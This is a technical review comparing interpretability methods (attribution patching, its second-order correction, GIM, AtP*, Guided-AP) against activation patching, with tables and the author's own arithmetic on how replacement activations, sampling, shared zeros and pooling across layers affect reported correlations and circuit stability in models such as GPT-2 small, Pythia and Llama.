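Zhang and Wang made this comparison on 14 combinations of model and task, using GPT-2 small and models from the Pythia, Qwen, Gemma and Llama families with up to nine billion parameters. The tasks were indirect object identification with the names swapped, completing a factual statement, and Greater-Than, in which a model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. For the last two tasks, they created the second prompt by replacing one early token with a random one. They measured the log-probability of the correct next token as the output.

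They also tested a correction, which adds the curvature in the direction of d to the straight-line estimate:

estimate = ∇M(a) · d + ½ dᵀHd.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M. Attribution patching failed on two toy functions: it estimated an effect of 0 for x², where the true effect is 1, and an effect of 1 for x(1 − x), where the true effect is 0. The added second-order term is +1 for x² and −1 for x(1 − x), which makes both estimates exact (own arithmetic). Computing the term takes one more backward pass.

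If the replacement activation is far from the original, the curvature changes between them and the correction can overshoot. A multi-step version divides d into K equal steps and corrects each one, which reduces the bound on the remaining error in proportion to 1/K².

Most of the relevant curvature comes from later layers. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

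### Error on the five largest effects

Zhang and Wang's main measure is top-5 relative error, which is the mean absolute error on the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the range of the true effects. Errors on other components, including those with near-zero effects, don't count. A method therefore gains nothing by predicting zero everywhere, but it also isn't penalized for false alarms outside the true top five.

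The table gives this error, in percent, for attention heads in half of the combinations. GIM is a rival method.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | GIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 54.7 |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 41.4 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 34.1 |
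| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 75.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | 71.4 |

The one-step correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations. In the other, Pythia-410M with indirect objects, it overshot and more than doubled the error. The five-step version beat attribution patching in all 13 combinations for which Zhang and Wang report it.

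One of the best results, for Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than, is doubtful. The one-step correction cut the error there from 7.4% to 0.6%. Zhang and Wang leave the other methods blank in that row because Gemma splits two-digit numbers into separate tokens, which the task does not allow. The same problem should affect the two errors they do report.

Zhang and Wang also ran integrated gradients on one head at a time, using ten points. This method and the multi-step correction should both converge on the true effect as they use more steps. On the three factual tasks where both ran, they agree to within 0.5 percentage points, yet both miss the measured effects by 32% to 64%. A mismatch between the quantity they estimate and the one that activation patching measured could explain this large shared error, while curvature is unlikely to.

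In Zhang and Wang's results for GPT-2 small on indirect objects, the one-step correction lowers top-5 relative error on attention heads by 34% (own arithmetic), not the 72% to 90% they state. The larger percentages match a different measure in their appendix, based on the relative error of every head on every prompt. The median of that error falls from 5.1% to 1.3% for GPT-2 small. Since most heads have small effects, the median mainly describes heads that nobody would put in a circuit.

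The reliability score, which divides the curvature term by the size of the estimate to flag untrustworthy estimates, also works less well when effects are small. On Pythia-410M, it detected relative errors above 50% with an AUROC of only 0.70. At the recommended cut-off, it flagged 40% of components, with a recall of 89% and a precision of 36%. Flagging components at random would give a precision of about 16% (own arithmetic). When Zhang and Wang split the components into quarters by the size of the true effect, the AUROC was above 0.97 in the upper three quarters on every model they tested. The score therefore works well except on the smallest effects, where a large relative error usually matters least.

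### One head among 144

Attribution patching's ranking of all heads agreed moderately with the ranking by measured effect. Kendall's tau ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M on indirect objects to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on facts. If there are no ties, 68% and 86% of pairs, respectively, were in the same order in both rankings (own arithmetic). The correction barely changed tau, by between −0.001 and +0.015.

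Zhang and Wang argue that the gains occur at the circuit boundary, the point in the ranking where a researcher decides which heads to include. Their example is L4H11, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small. They describe it as detecting repeated names, but in Wang and colleagues' circuit it is a previous-token head, which copies information about each word to the position after it. Its true effect of 0.765 was the 7th largest of 144. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, just outside a circuit of 26 heads. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score had flagged the head in advance.

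| Size of list | True top heads found by attribution patching | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 15 | 14 | 15 |
| 20 | 19 | 20 |
| 26 | 25 | 26 |

L4H11 accounts for the entire gain in the last three rows. It belongs in each of those lists, but attribution patching ranks it 27th, too low for any of them, so it must be the one missing head. In the first row, L4H11 is still missing after the correction because it ranks 12th, outside the top ten, so the head gained there is a different one (own arithmetic).

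Kendall's tau barely reflects this improvement. Moving one head up 15 places changes the order of 15 of the 10,296 pairs, which raises tau by at most 0.003 (own arithmetic). The reported tau for this task fell from 0.568 to 0.567.

On Pythia-410M, by contrast, the one-step correction raised tau from 0.350 to 0.352 but more than doubled the top-5 error and lowered NDCG for the top five from 1.00 to 0.70. Zhang and Wang's NDCG values are consistent with a binary version of the measure, which counts only whether each listed head belongs in the true top five. If they used that version, 0.70 means that the third- and fifth-ranked heads did not belong there (own arithmetic).

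Under the same reading, two of their results conflict. Attribution patching gets a perfect top-ten NDCG on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, even though its top ten omits L4H11. This might be because the NDCG calculation averages absolute scores over prompts, whereas L4H11's ranks may come from signed averages or a different set of prompts.

### GIM and AtP*

GIM had a higher top-5 error than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. Its lists of top heads were also worse in 17 of 18 comparisons. With Llama-3.1-8B on facts, it found 24% of the true top five, compared with 46% for attribution patching.

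Edin and colleagues built GIM for a different purpose, to find circuits of edges that keep working when everything outside them is replaced. GIM changes how gradients pass through the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into shares that add up to 1. When a patch lowers the attention to one word, the shares of other words rise. If those words carry the same information, the output hardly changes. GIM removes this self-repair from the gradient because it can obscure a component's contribution.

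That makes sense when many parts of the network change at once and fewer parts remain to make the repair. Activation patching on a single head leaves the rest of the model intact, so the true effect includes the repair. A score that excludes the repair estimates a different quantity, which probably explains much of GIM's error on single heads.

Even for single heads, which method looks more accurate depends on the error statistic. In a test with 20 prompts on Pythia-410M, GIM's error over all heads was 2.6%, against 4.4% for attribution patching (both apparently medians). On the same model, GIM's top-5 error was higher than attribution patching's on all three tasks. GIM could therefore be more accurate for a typical head but less accurate for the heads that matter.

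AtP*, which Kramár and colleagues proposed in 2024, was an earlier attempt to fix attribution patching. It recomputes the attention weights after the replacement instead of relying on their gradient, which handles saturated attention. It also repeats the backward pass with the gradient blocked at a different layer each time, so that direct and indirect effects don't cancel in every estimate. Zhang and Wang found no official code and rebuilt the method from its description. In the 20-prompt test, AtP* cut the error by 34% for attention heads but only 4% for neurons, compared with 77% and 67% for the one-step correction.

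### Lower average error, same top ten

Guided-AP, the method with which Zhang and colleagues improved gradient estimates on Gemma-2-9B, makes the difference between average error and ranking especially clear. It works on one prompt and one layer at a time:

1. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all 14,336 neurons in the layer.
2. Activation patching measures 64 of them, drawn equally from eight bands of estimated size.
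3. The method takes the median error of those 64 estimates and adds it to every estimate it will not check.
4. Activation patching measures another 192 neurons, those with the largest estimates, and these exact values replace the estimates.

The baseline has the same running time as Guided-AP but measures only the neurons with the largest estimates. Guided-AP's mean absolute error was lower than the baseline's by 17% on indirect objects, 20% on subject-verb agreement and 26% on facts. Both methods had nearly perfect recall of the ten largest effects.

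Recall had little room to improve, and the correction was unlikely to improve it anyway, because it adds the same number to every unmeasured estimate. This leaves their order by signed value unchanged, along with every rank correlation and AUROC among them based on that order. The correction would also do nothing in a layer where more than half of the neurons were shared zeros, because the median error would be zero (own arithmetic). It helps on Gemma because the small errors there tend to share a sign.

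Zhang and colleagues also report the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects. The all-zero prediction would score 100% on this measure. The results on 30 prompts per task were as follows.

| Method | Indirect objects | Facts | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 1.83% | 1.40% |
| Measuring the largest estimates | 1.29% | 1.73% | 0.91% |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 1.23% | 0.72% |

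By my calculation, uncorrected attribution patching was already about 55 to 70 times better than predicting zero. On facts, the 26% reduction amounts to only half a percentage point of the total effect.

Whether Guided-AP is worth using depends on the accuracy a researcher needs. To bring the error below 1% on the indirect-object task, the baseline needed 2,416 measurements per layer and took 7.9 times as long as Guided-AP. On subject-verb agreement, the baseline needed only 32 measurements and was faster than Guided-AP. On the facts task, Guided-AP did not bring the error below 1%.

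Zhang and colleagues also corrected estimates of effects averaged over many prompts for the attention heads of two Qwen models. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts, starting with the largest estimates. They then added each measured head's average error to its average estimate on 100 new prompts. On facts, this cut the mean absolute error of the averages by 75% to 79%, although only 13% to 18% of heads had any measurements. Using the exact measurements themselves as estimates of the average effects was 6 to 15 times worse. The researchers could not establish that the correction improved recall of the ten largest average effects.

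On indirect objects with Qwen2.5-7B, the same correction raised the error by 52%. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the head's true average error and is less than twice as large. Because the calibration favors large estimates, its data on a head come mostly from prompts where that head's estimate is large, and the head's error on those prompts can differ from its usual error.

Reducing mean absolute error can conflict with maintaining top-ten recall. One variant learns from curvature instead of exact measurements and chooses which heads to verify on each new prompt. In one setting with Qwen3-8B on indirect objects, it lowered the error by 11% but reduced recall from 99.2% to 97.0%.

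### Gaps between Pearson and Spearman

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced how learned features influence one another inside FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. For each of 86 chosen features, they built a graph of the earlier features that feed into it. They took the 30 most influential features in each graph, removed each one from the original model, and measured how much the other 29 changed.

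The median Pearson correlation between predicted and measured influence was 0.78 for graphs of image features and 0.76 for graphs of text features. The median Spearman correlations were lower, at 0.69 and 0.56. Scatter plots suggest that Pearson is higher because it depends mostly on the strongest influences, where predictions track measurements well. Spearman weights all ranks equally, and among weaker influences, pairs with the same predicted influence can differ tenfold in measured effect.

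Mazur and colleagues attribute the order of these weak pairs to noise, which may be right, but part of the scatter could come from the prediction itself. The prediction adds up the absolute strengths of all paths between two features, so it can be large even if two paths cancel. Repeating the measurements would help separate the two explanations, because cancellation would give the same small effect each time.

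Mazur and colleagues discard pairs in which the predicted and measured influence are both below 10⁻¹², which prevents shared zeros from inflating the correlation. Thirty features make 870 ordered pairs. At least half of these run from a later feature to an earlier one or connect features in the same layer, so both values must be zero. If they had kept 435 such pairs, predictions unrelated to the other 435 effects would still have given a Spearman correlation of about 0.86 (own arithmetic).

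When there are few components, a single one can produce the gap. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, examined two reward models, which score the quality of chatbot answers and are used to train chatbots. A reward model's score is a weighted sum of its final activations, so applying the same weights to a component's output gives that component's direct contribution. This estimate is simpler than attribution patching because it omits any influence through later layers. Nadaf compared it with activation patching for 64 components (the attention and MLP blocks of 32 layers), using one pair of answers for each of three qualities.

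The Spearman correlations ranged from −0.45 to +0.13. For correctness in the model ArmoRM, Spearman was 0.125 (p = 0.33), while Pearson was 0.42 (p = 0.0005). Nadaf attributes such differences to single extreme components. This is plausible, because if 63 components have unrelated scores and effects, and a 64th lies 6.8 standard deviations above their average on both, Pearson is 0.42 and Spearman about 0.05 (own arithmetic). The small p-value doesn't rule this out, since the usual test for Pearson assumes data without such outliers.

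In the other model, Skywork, the last three MLPs had the largest direct contributions for helpfulness, while the first two MLPs and the first attention block had the largest patching effects. Nadaf explains this by redundancy, since parallel paths can replace a late MLP but not an early one. The design is probably another cause, because the direct contributions describe only the final token, whereas patching swaps a block's activations along the whole text. Swapping the first MLP's activations at every token is nearly the same as giving the model a different answer to read.

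### Agreement in one model but not in another

Agreement between attribution patching and activation patching in one model doesn't guarantee agreement in another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) applied both methods to two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They changed the instructions, for example by replacing "left" with "right", and patched the layers that generate the robot's movements. Attribution patching closely tracked activation patching in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5.

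GR00T N1.7 processes language in separate layers, while π0.5 processes it through attention shared with the rest of the model. The models also differ in many other ways, and two models are too few to tell which difference matters. But a researcher who had validated attribution patching only on GR00T N1.7 could easily have trusted it on π0.5.

Wulff and Cangelosi used attribution patching to identify promising layers and then verified those layers with activation patching. This procedure catches layers that attribution patching overrates, but a layer whose effect was wrongly estimated as zero would never be tested with activation patching.

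### Which components get measured

Researchers often measure only a sample of components, and how they draw it can change the correlation a great deal.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, calculated how strongly each component of five Pythia models feeds into later ones. To test these scores, they removed a component's output from the input to later attention heads or later MLPs and measured how much worse the model predicted text. They tested the input embedding and five components from every layer except the last, choosing the five to cover the range of scores. For Pythia-2.8B, this is 156 of 1,024 components (own arithmetic).

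Spreading a sample over the score range makes sense when most scores are close together, because a random five might all be negligible. But it also raises the correlation. If the relationship between scores and effects is linear with constant scatter, and the sampled scores have k times the standard deviation of all scores, a Pearson correlation of r becomes

kr ÷ √(1 − r² + k²r²).

Suppose 33 components have normally distributed scores, and five are chosen with scores evenly spaced from lowest to highest. The standard deviation of those five scores is about 1.5 times that of all 33 (k ≈ 1.5), which raises a correlation of 0.5 to about 0.65 (own arithmetic).

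Sampling components across the range of scores can change the correlation far more when effects are sparse. Suppose ten of 1,000 components have true effects of 1 through 10, and the other 990 have zero effects that measurement noise turns into tiny random numbers. A method that scores the ten exactly and gives the rest small scores gets an average Spearman correlation of 0.03 over all components. If we sample only five components, with scores near 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, four of them have nonzero true effects and the correlation is 1 (own arithmetic).

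The sample correlation is arguably the fairer measure of this method, but it would usually be just as high for a much worse one. Suppose the worse method scores five of the ten important components correctly, with scores spread across the range, and gives the other five scores near zero. A sample of four high-scoring components and one of the 995 near zero will include a missed component only about 0.5% of the time. In the other 99.5% of samples, the correlation is 1, although the method misses half of the important components (own arithmetic). Finding the missed components requires measuring the effects of many low-scoring components.

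Leaving out small effects has similar consequences. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) examines the text a model reads instead of its internal parts, comparing scores from integrated gradients with the effect of removing pieces of the model's reasoning. The correlation was lower when the comparison included every token in ten randomly chosen responses. The paper suggests that noise may have more influence there because most tokens have low scores.

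Zhang and Wang tested their correction on learned features in two layers of GPT-2 small. Each layer has a dictionary of 24,576 features, and they kept only those with a measured true effect above 10⁻⁸ in size, about 2,500 per layer. Before the correction, attribution patching had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.9996 with the true effects. The correction reduced the mean absolute error by 81% to 86%, but the correlation was already too close to 1 to rise much. The filter also removes every feature with a true effect of zero, including any with a high score, so the test cannot detect false positives of that kind.

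*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) applies a similar filter when it checks whether scores predict the sign of an effect. It counts only features with nonzero measured effects and treats a score of zero on any of them as a disagreement. Because features with no measured effect are excluded, scoring them zero doesn't raise a method's sign agreement, and scoring them high doesn't lower it here either.

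### Pooling across layers

Chen, Plaat and van Stein report two Spearman correlations for each test. One is the average of the correlations within each layer, and the other is computed on the pooled components of all layers.

| Model | Attention: within layers | Attention: pooled | MLPs: within layers | MLPs: pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
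| Pythia-1.4B | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Pooling components across layers can inflate the correlation between scores and effects. Suppose a network has L layers of equal size, and scores and effects are unrelated within each layer. If every component in a layer has both a higher score and a larger effect than every component in the layer before, the pooled Spearman correlation is 1 − 1/L², which is 0.75 for two layers and 0.99 for twelve. A method could get this correlation by outputting the layer number plus a little noise.

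Pooling layers can also hide a good ranking within each layer. If the scores rank effects perfectly within each of two layers but put the layers themselves in the wrong order, the pooled rank correlation is −0.5 (own arithmetic).

In the Pythia results, pooling raised the correlation in three of the ten comparisons and lowered it in seven, so differences between layers don't explain the high values. The within-layer averages are also far above chance. A Spearman correlation from five unrelated points has a standard deviation of 0.5, but averaging over the 31 layers tested in Pythia-2.8B reduces this to 0.09 (own arithmetic). The scores clearly have some predictive value, but the size of the correlations still reflects the spread-out sample, so they don't estimate the correlation among all components.

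A related choice is which layers to include in a ranking. Chen and colleagues also checked their scores against the Greater-Than circuit, which Hanna and colleagues had traced in GPT-2 small by patching connections. In that circuit, the MLP in layer 8 relies on six attention heads. Among the 74 components feeding into this MLP, the highest-ranked of the six had a median rank of 10. A random ordering would put the highest-ranked of the six at 10.7 on average (own arithmetic).

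After Chen and colleagues removed the input embedding and the first layer's components, 60 candidates remained and the median rank improved to 2, against 8.7 for a random ordering (own arithmetic). They removed these because the first layer contributes strongly to everything later, much like a constant. On the indirect-object task, the first layer's heads kept their high scores even when the researchers changed the names so that there was no longer a right answer. A method that cannot distinguish such a constant contribution from a task-specific one will look accurate only if the first layer is excluded.

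## Intervention studies: how inputs and replacement activations change the ground truth

Setting an activation to zero removes a constant contribution like that of GPT-2 small's first layer, but swapping in the activation from a similar prompt preserves it. The two measured effects can therefore differ even when both are exact, so a method that predicts one well may score poorly against the other.

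### What each replacement tests

| Replacement | What goes in place of the original activation | What a large effect indicates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched prompt | The activation on a prompt that differs in a few words | The component carries information that depends on those words |
| Random resample | The activation on another prompt from the same task | The component carries something that varies across the task |
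| Mean | The average activation over a set of prompts | The same, but without pushing the network towards one particular wrong answer |
| Zero | Zeros | The component contributes something, even if it is the same on every prompt |
| Gaussian noise | Activations from a run with random numbers added to the key words' embeddings | The component carries information about those words, or the noise has disrupted later layers |
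| Optimal constant | The fixed value that harms the output least | No fixed value can stand in for the component |

The mean activation depends on which texts are averaged. An average over indirect-object sentences keeps the information that a name comes next, because a name comes next in all of them. An average over general web text mostly loses that information, so using it as the replacement is more like replacing the activation with zero.

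Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which replacing an activation can harm the output. Deletion is harm from losing the information in the original activation, and spoofing is harm from misleading information in the new one. In their example, a classifier relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component's information, the classifier should give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead receives its activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of one, and the loss is infinite.

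### Damaging one run or restoring another

Researchers can also patch in either direction between the original prompt, x, and the second prompt, x′. In damaging, they put the component's activation from x′ into the run on x and measure how much the output falls. In restoring, they put the activation from x into the run on x′ and measure how much of the original output returns.

The direction of patching can determine which components have zero effects. Suppose two activations, u and v, are both 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the second. The table shows what happens to the output when a researcher patches u alone (own arithmetic).

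| Output | Damaging u | Restoring u |
| --- | --- | --- |
| u × v (both are necessary) | −1 | 0 |
| u + v − uv (either is enough) | 0 | 1 |

Attribution patching gives the correct value in all four cases, as long as the gradient comes from the run being patched. But when the estimated and true effects are both zero in one patching direction, both are large in the other. Backup heads resemble the second row.

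Papers don't always agree on which direction a method uses. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists ACDC as damaging the original run, while *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) describes it as a restoring method.

When a researcher tests a whole circuit by restoring its activations in the run on x′, those activations can also influence the output through connections outside the circuit. If the researcher instead starts from x and replaces every connection outside the circuit, information about x can flow only through the circuit. Miller and colleagues point out that both tests are called faithfulness.

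### Fifteen positions

Matched prompts produce many ties when researchers score each component separately at each word position. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a cold drink to" has fifteen tokens, counting the comma. Replacing the second "John", the tenth token, with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. Activations at the first nine positions are the same in both prompts, so the effects of all components at those positions tie at zero.

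The 144 heads of GPT-2 small at fifteen positions make 2,160 components. Of these, 1,296 (60%) are shared zeros. By the formula for shared zeros, a method with no skill on the remaining 40% has an expected Spearman correlation of 0.92 on absolute values and an expected tau-b of 0.75. Heads in the last layer add a few more zeros because they cannot influence the next word from positions 10 to 14. This raises the share to 63% and the expected Spearman correlation to 0.93 (own arithmetic).

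The result depends on where the prompts first differ. If the researcher changes "Mary" at the second position, only one position comes before the change, and the same useless method averages 0.19. If only the last token differs, it averages 0.998 (my arithmetic, excluding the last-layer zeros). So in a comparison across tasks, a method can score higher on some tasks just because the change comes later in the prompt.

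Mean or zero replacement removes most of these ties. With zeros, only the last layer's heads at the first fourteen positions, 8% of the total, are certain to have no effect, and the expected Spearman correlation falls to 0.22 (own arithmetic). With means, a position stays tied if all the averaged prompts are identical up to that point. Li and Janson's Greater-Than prompts all follow one template that begins with "The", so a separate mean for each position leaves the first word's activations unchanged.

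But switching to zeros or means also changes what the researcher measures. A researcher can keep the matched prompt and reduce the ties by scoring only the positions from the first changed word onwards. In the example, this leaves 864 components, of which 7% are shared zeros, and the expected Spearman correlation is 0.19 (own arithmetic). Patching each head at all positions at once also works, because every head then has some activations that differ.

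### Noise compared with a different word

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, made the first systematic comparison of these choices. They disrupted prompts either with Gaussian noise or by replacing a key word with a similar one, then restored some of the activations from the original run. They did not test the reverse, which is to damage parts of the original run.

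One experiment restored the activations of groups of neighboring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". When the prompt was corrupted with noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16. When its subject was replaced with another, such as "The Colosseum", the peak was hardly visible. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on the size of the group. But on some arithmetic tasks with another model, GPT-J, word replacement gave sharper results than noise.

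In the indirect object task, Zhang and Nanda counted a head in GPT-2 small as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured the probability of the correct name, they detected six of the 13 heads in the main groups of Wang and colleagues' circuit with noise, and six with word replacement. By my calculation, the two sets share at most four heads, because the numbers detected in each group differ.

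Noise may break the network's normal operation, and some evidence supports this. The heads that copy the recipient's name, called name movers, normally give that name 58% of their attention. After a name swap, they behave the same way with the two names' roles reversed. After noise, they give 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers brought the logit difference back to 1.04 in the name-swap runs, but only to 0.49 in the noise runs. One early head that helps with the task on ordinary prompts had a negative effect under noise.

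The results also depend on which word the researcher changes. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name movers when they changed the second mention of the subject, but almost every technique found all three when they changed the two names at the start of the sentence.

A strong disruption can also hide negative effects. If the correct name has a probability of 0.03 in the disrupted run, restoring a harmful head can lower it by at most 0.03. One of the two heads that reduce the model's preference for the correct name went undetected for this reason. When all three names were random, the correct name's probability was 0.0005, and both heads went undetected. The logit difference has no such floor and still revealed both.

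### Different faithfulness scores for one circuit

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same method. They retested Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit, which originally recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference when all other heads were replaced with average activations. Wang and colleagues had also specified which connections between heads belong to the circuit. When Miller and colleagues replaced the other connections instead of whole heads, the median score was well above 100%. Replacing whole heads with activations from individual prompts instead of averages lowered the score, as did ignoring the word positions the circuit specifies.

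The result also depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Suppose the full model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.4 and 0.2. The ratio of the averages is 88%, but the average of the ratios is 143% (own arithmetic). On real prompts, Miller and colleagues saw some individual ratios in the tens of thousands of percent.

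Their most useful case for judging scoring methods is the compiled Tracr program that computes the fraction of letters that are "x". One connection in it carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information, so the connection is part of the circuit under zero replacement. It is not part of the circuit under resampling, because swapping in its value from another input changes nothing.

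ACDC's original evaluation used the zero-replacement circuit as the correct answer, but all three methods it tested used or approximated resampling, and none scored perfectly. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct answer by resampling, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly, both in this program and in a second compiled program. For two of the methods, they also switched from scoring heads and MLPs to scoring connections, so the change in replacement may not explain all of the improvement. ACDC already scored connections, so its earlier errors probably came from the mismatch between zero replacement and resampling.

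### A constant chosen to do the least harm

Li and Janson proposed replacing each component's activation with an optimal constant to remove as much spoofing as possible. This constant is the fixed activation that keeps the network's output closest to the original, on average over the task. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do better, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from the fixed values it might take, which cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses.

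There is no formula for the best constant, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. Mueller and colleagues do the same in MIB, with at most 1,000 training steps, so in practice "optimal" means the best value found in training.

Li and Janson measured the effects of all 144 heads and 12 MLPs in GPT-2 small on predicting indirect objects, using six types of replacement activation. They measured each effect as the KL divergence from the original output, which cannot be negative, so helpful and harmful components both get positive effects. They made their matched prompts by replacing the names with random ones.

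| Replacement | Rank correlation with matched-prompt effects | Average effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.0405 |
| Random resample | 0.828 | 0.0559 |
| Mean over the matched prompts | 0.833 | 0.0412 |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 0.0035 |
| Matched prompt | 1 | 0.0296 |

For the median component, the optimal-constant effect was 89% of the matched-prompt effect. But the average optimal-constant effect was only 12% of the average matched-prompt effect (my calculation), so the two replacements must differ greatly on a few components with large effects. The rank correlation of 0.907 does not reflect this difference.

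The replacement also changes how sparse the effects look. Li and Janson repeated the factual-recall experiment on GPT-2 XL, restoring five attention layers at a time at the last word. With noise, the best group recovered 20.2% of the lost probability, and a stretch of middle layers averaged 7.0%. With an optimized constant in place of the subject, the best group recovered 42.6%, and the same middle layers averaged 1.7%. The peak was about 3 times the middle-layer average with noise and 25 times with the constant (own arithmetic). It would be hard to find a threshold that separates the important layers as cleanly with noise as with the constant. However, Li and Janson trained the constant to make restoration work as well as possible, which may account for part of the higher peak.

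The choice of replacement activation also changes how good a circuit appears. Li and Janson compared the hand-traced indirect-object circuit with the best circuits their search found. With the optimal constant, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss than the hand-traced one. With the other replacements, smaller circuits had 84% to 85% lower loss. Li and Janson take this as support for the optimal constant, because careful manual work should have found the parts that matter. But this assumes the hand-traced circuit is nearly right, and the results from the other replacements cast doubt on that.

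### Variation from prompt to prompt

Even with a fixed type of replacement, a component's effect changes with the prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small by patching every edge exactly, one input at a time, on the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks. The coefficient of variation of an edge's effect across inputs (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was often close to 0.5. For EAP, it was often above 1.

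The ratio of standard deviation to mean doesn't establish their conclusion that EAP adds substantial noise of its own, though the conclusion may be true. EAP's scores generally had both a lower mean and a lower standard deviation than the exact effects. If an exact effect has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and EAP shrinks these to 0.3 and 0.4, the ratio rises from 0.5 to 1.3 even though the scores vary less (own arithmetic). Comparing estimated and exact effects input by input would separate noise from shrinkage.

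A standard deviation half the size of the mean (a ratio of 0.5) is also less of a concern after averaging. Over 100 independent prompts, the standard error is 5% of the mean, or 10% if the ratio is 1 (own arithmetic). Averages this precise can still produce unstable circuits if many edges have scores close to the cut-off.

To test stability, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of the dataset's prompts, with replacement, and used EAP-IG to find a circuit from each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.56 across GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Two equal-sized circuits with this index share 72% of their edges (own arithmetic), far more than two random selections from tens of thousands of edges would.

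Scores varied widely around the average. Both Llama models scored between 0.33 and 0.42 on indirect objects and Greater-Than, and between 0.66 and 0.69 on subject-verb agreement. GPT-2 small scored 0.67 on indirect objects and 1.00 on agreement, where its circuit was a single edge, which makes stability easy to achieve. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable when its average overlap is above 0.8, and only this one of the eight circuits qualifies.

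Circuits were more stable across new datasets (average overlap 0.79) and paraphrased prompts (0.80) than across bootstrap resamples. It would be odd if new prompts really changed circuits less than resampling old ones. For the base Llama model on indirect objects, the circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap runs but on only 15% with new datasets. The two sets of runs probably differ in more than how the team drew the prompts.

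The team also varied the replacement activations while still using EAP-IG. The table shows how much each circuit overlaps with a median circuit, which they computed from seven settings for each model and task.

| Model and task | Matched prompt | Mean | Separate mean for each position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, indirect objects | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
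| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, agreement | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect objects | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

In GPT-2 small, replacing activations with those from the matched prompt or with the mean gave the same 20 edges. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the matched prompt gave an indirect-object circuit of seven edges and the position-specific mean gave one of six, with only two edges in common (own arithmetic). The lowest overlap that Méloux and colleagues highlight, 0.086 on Greater-Than, comes from changing both the replacement and the way of averaging over prompts, so it doesn't measure the effect of the replacement alone.

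The result depended on the amount of Gaussian noise. Across nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5 on GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits was most variable at about 0.2. Varying many settings at once on Greater-Than produced 330 circuits, which together contained only 464 of the 32,491 edges. Four edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits according to the paper's frequency list, although its text gives seven. There may be a small stable core, which the Jaccard index can miss because it counts all edges equally.

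Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this last point and other limits. They tested circuits only from the EAP family, on three simple tasks, and computed exact effects only in GPT-2 small. They also note that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally correct, since more data or better estimates might remove some of the instability.

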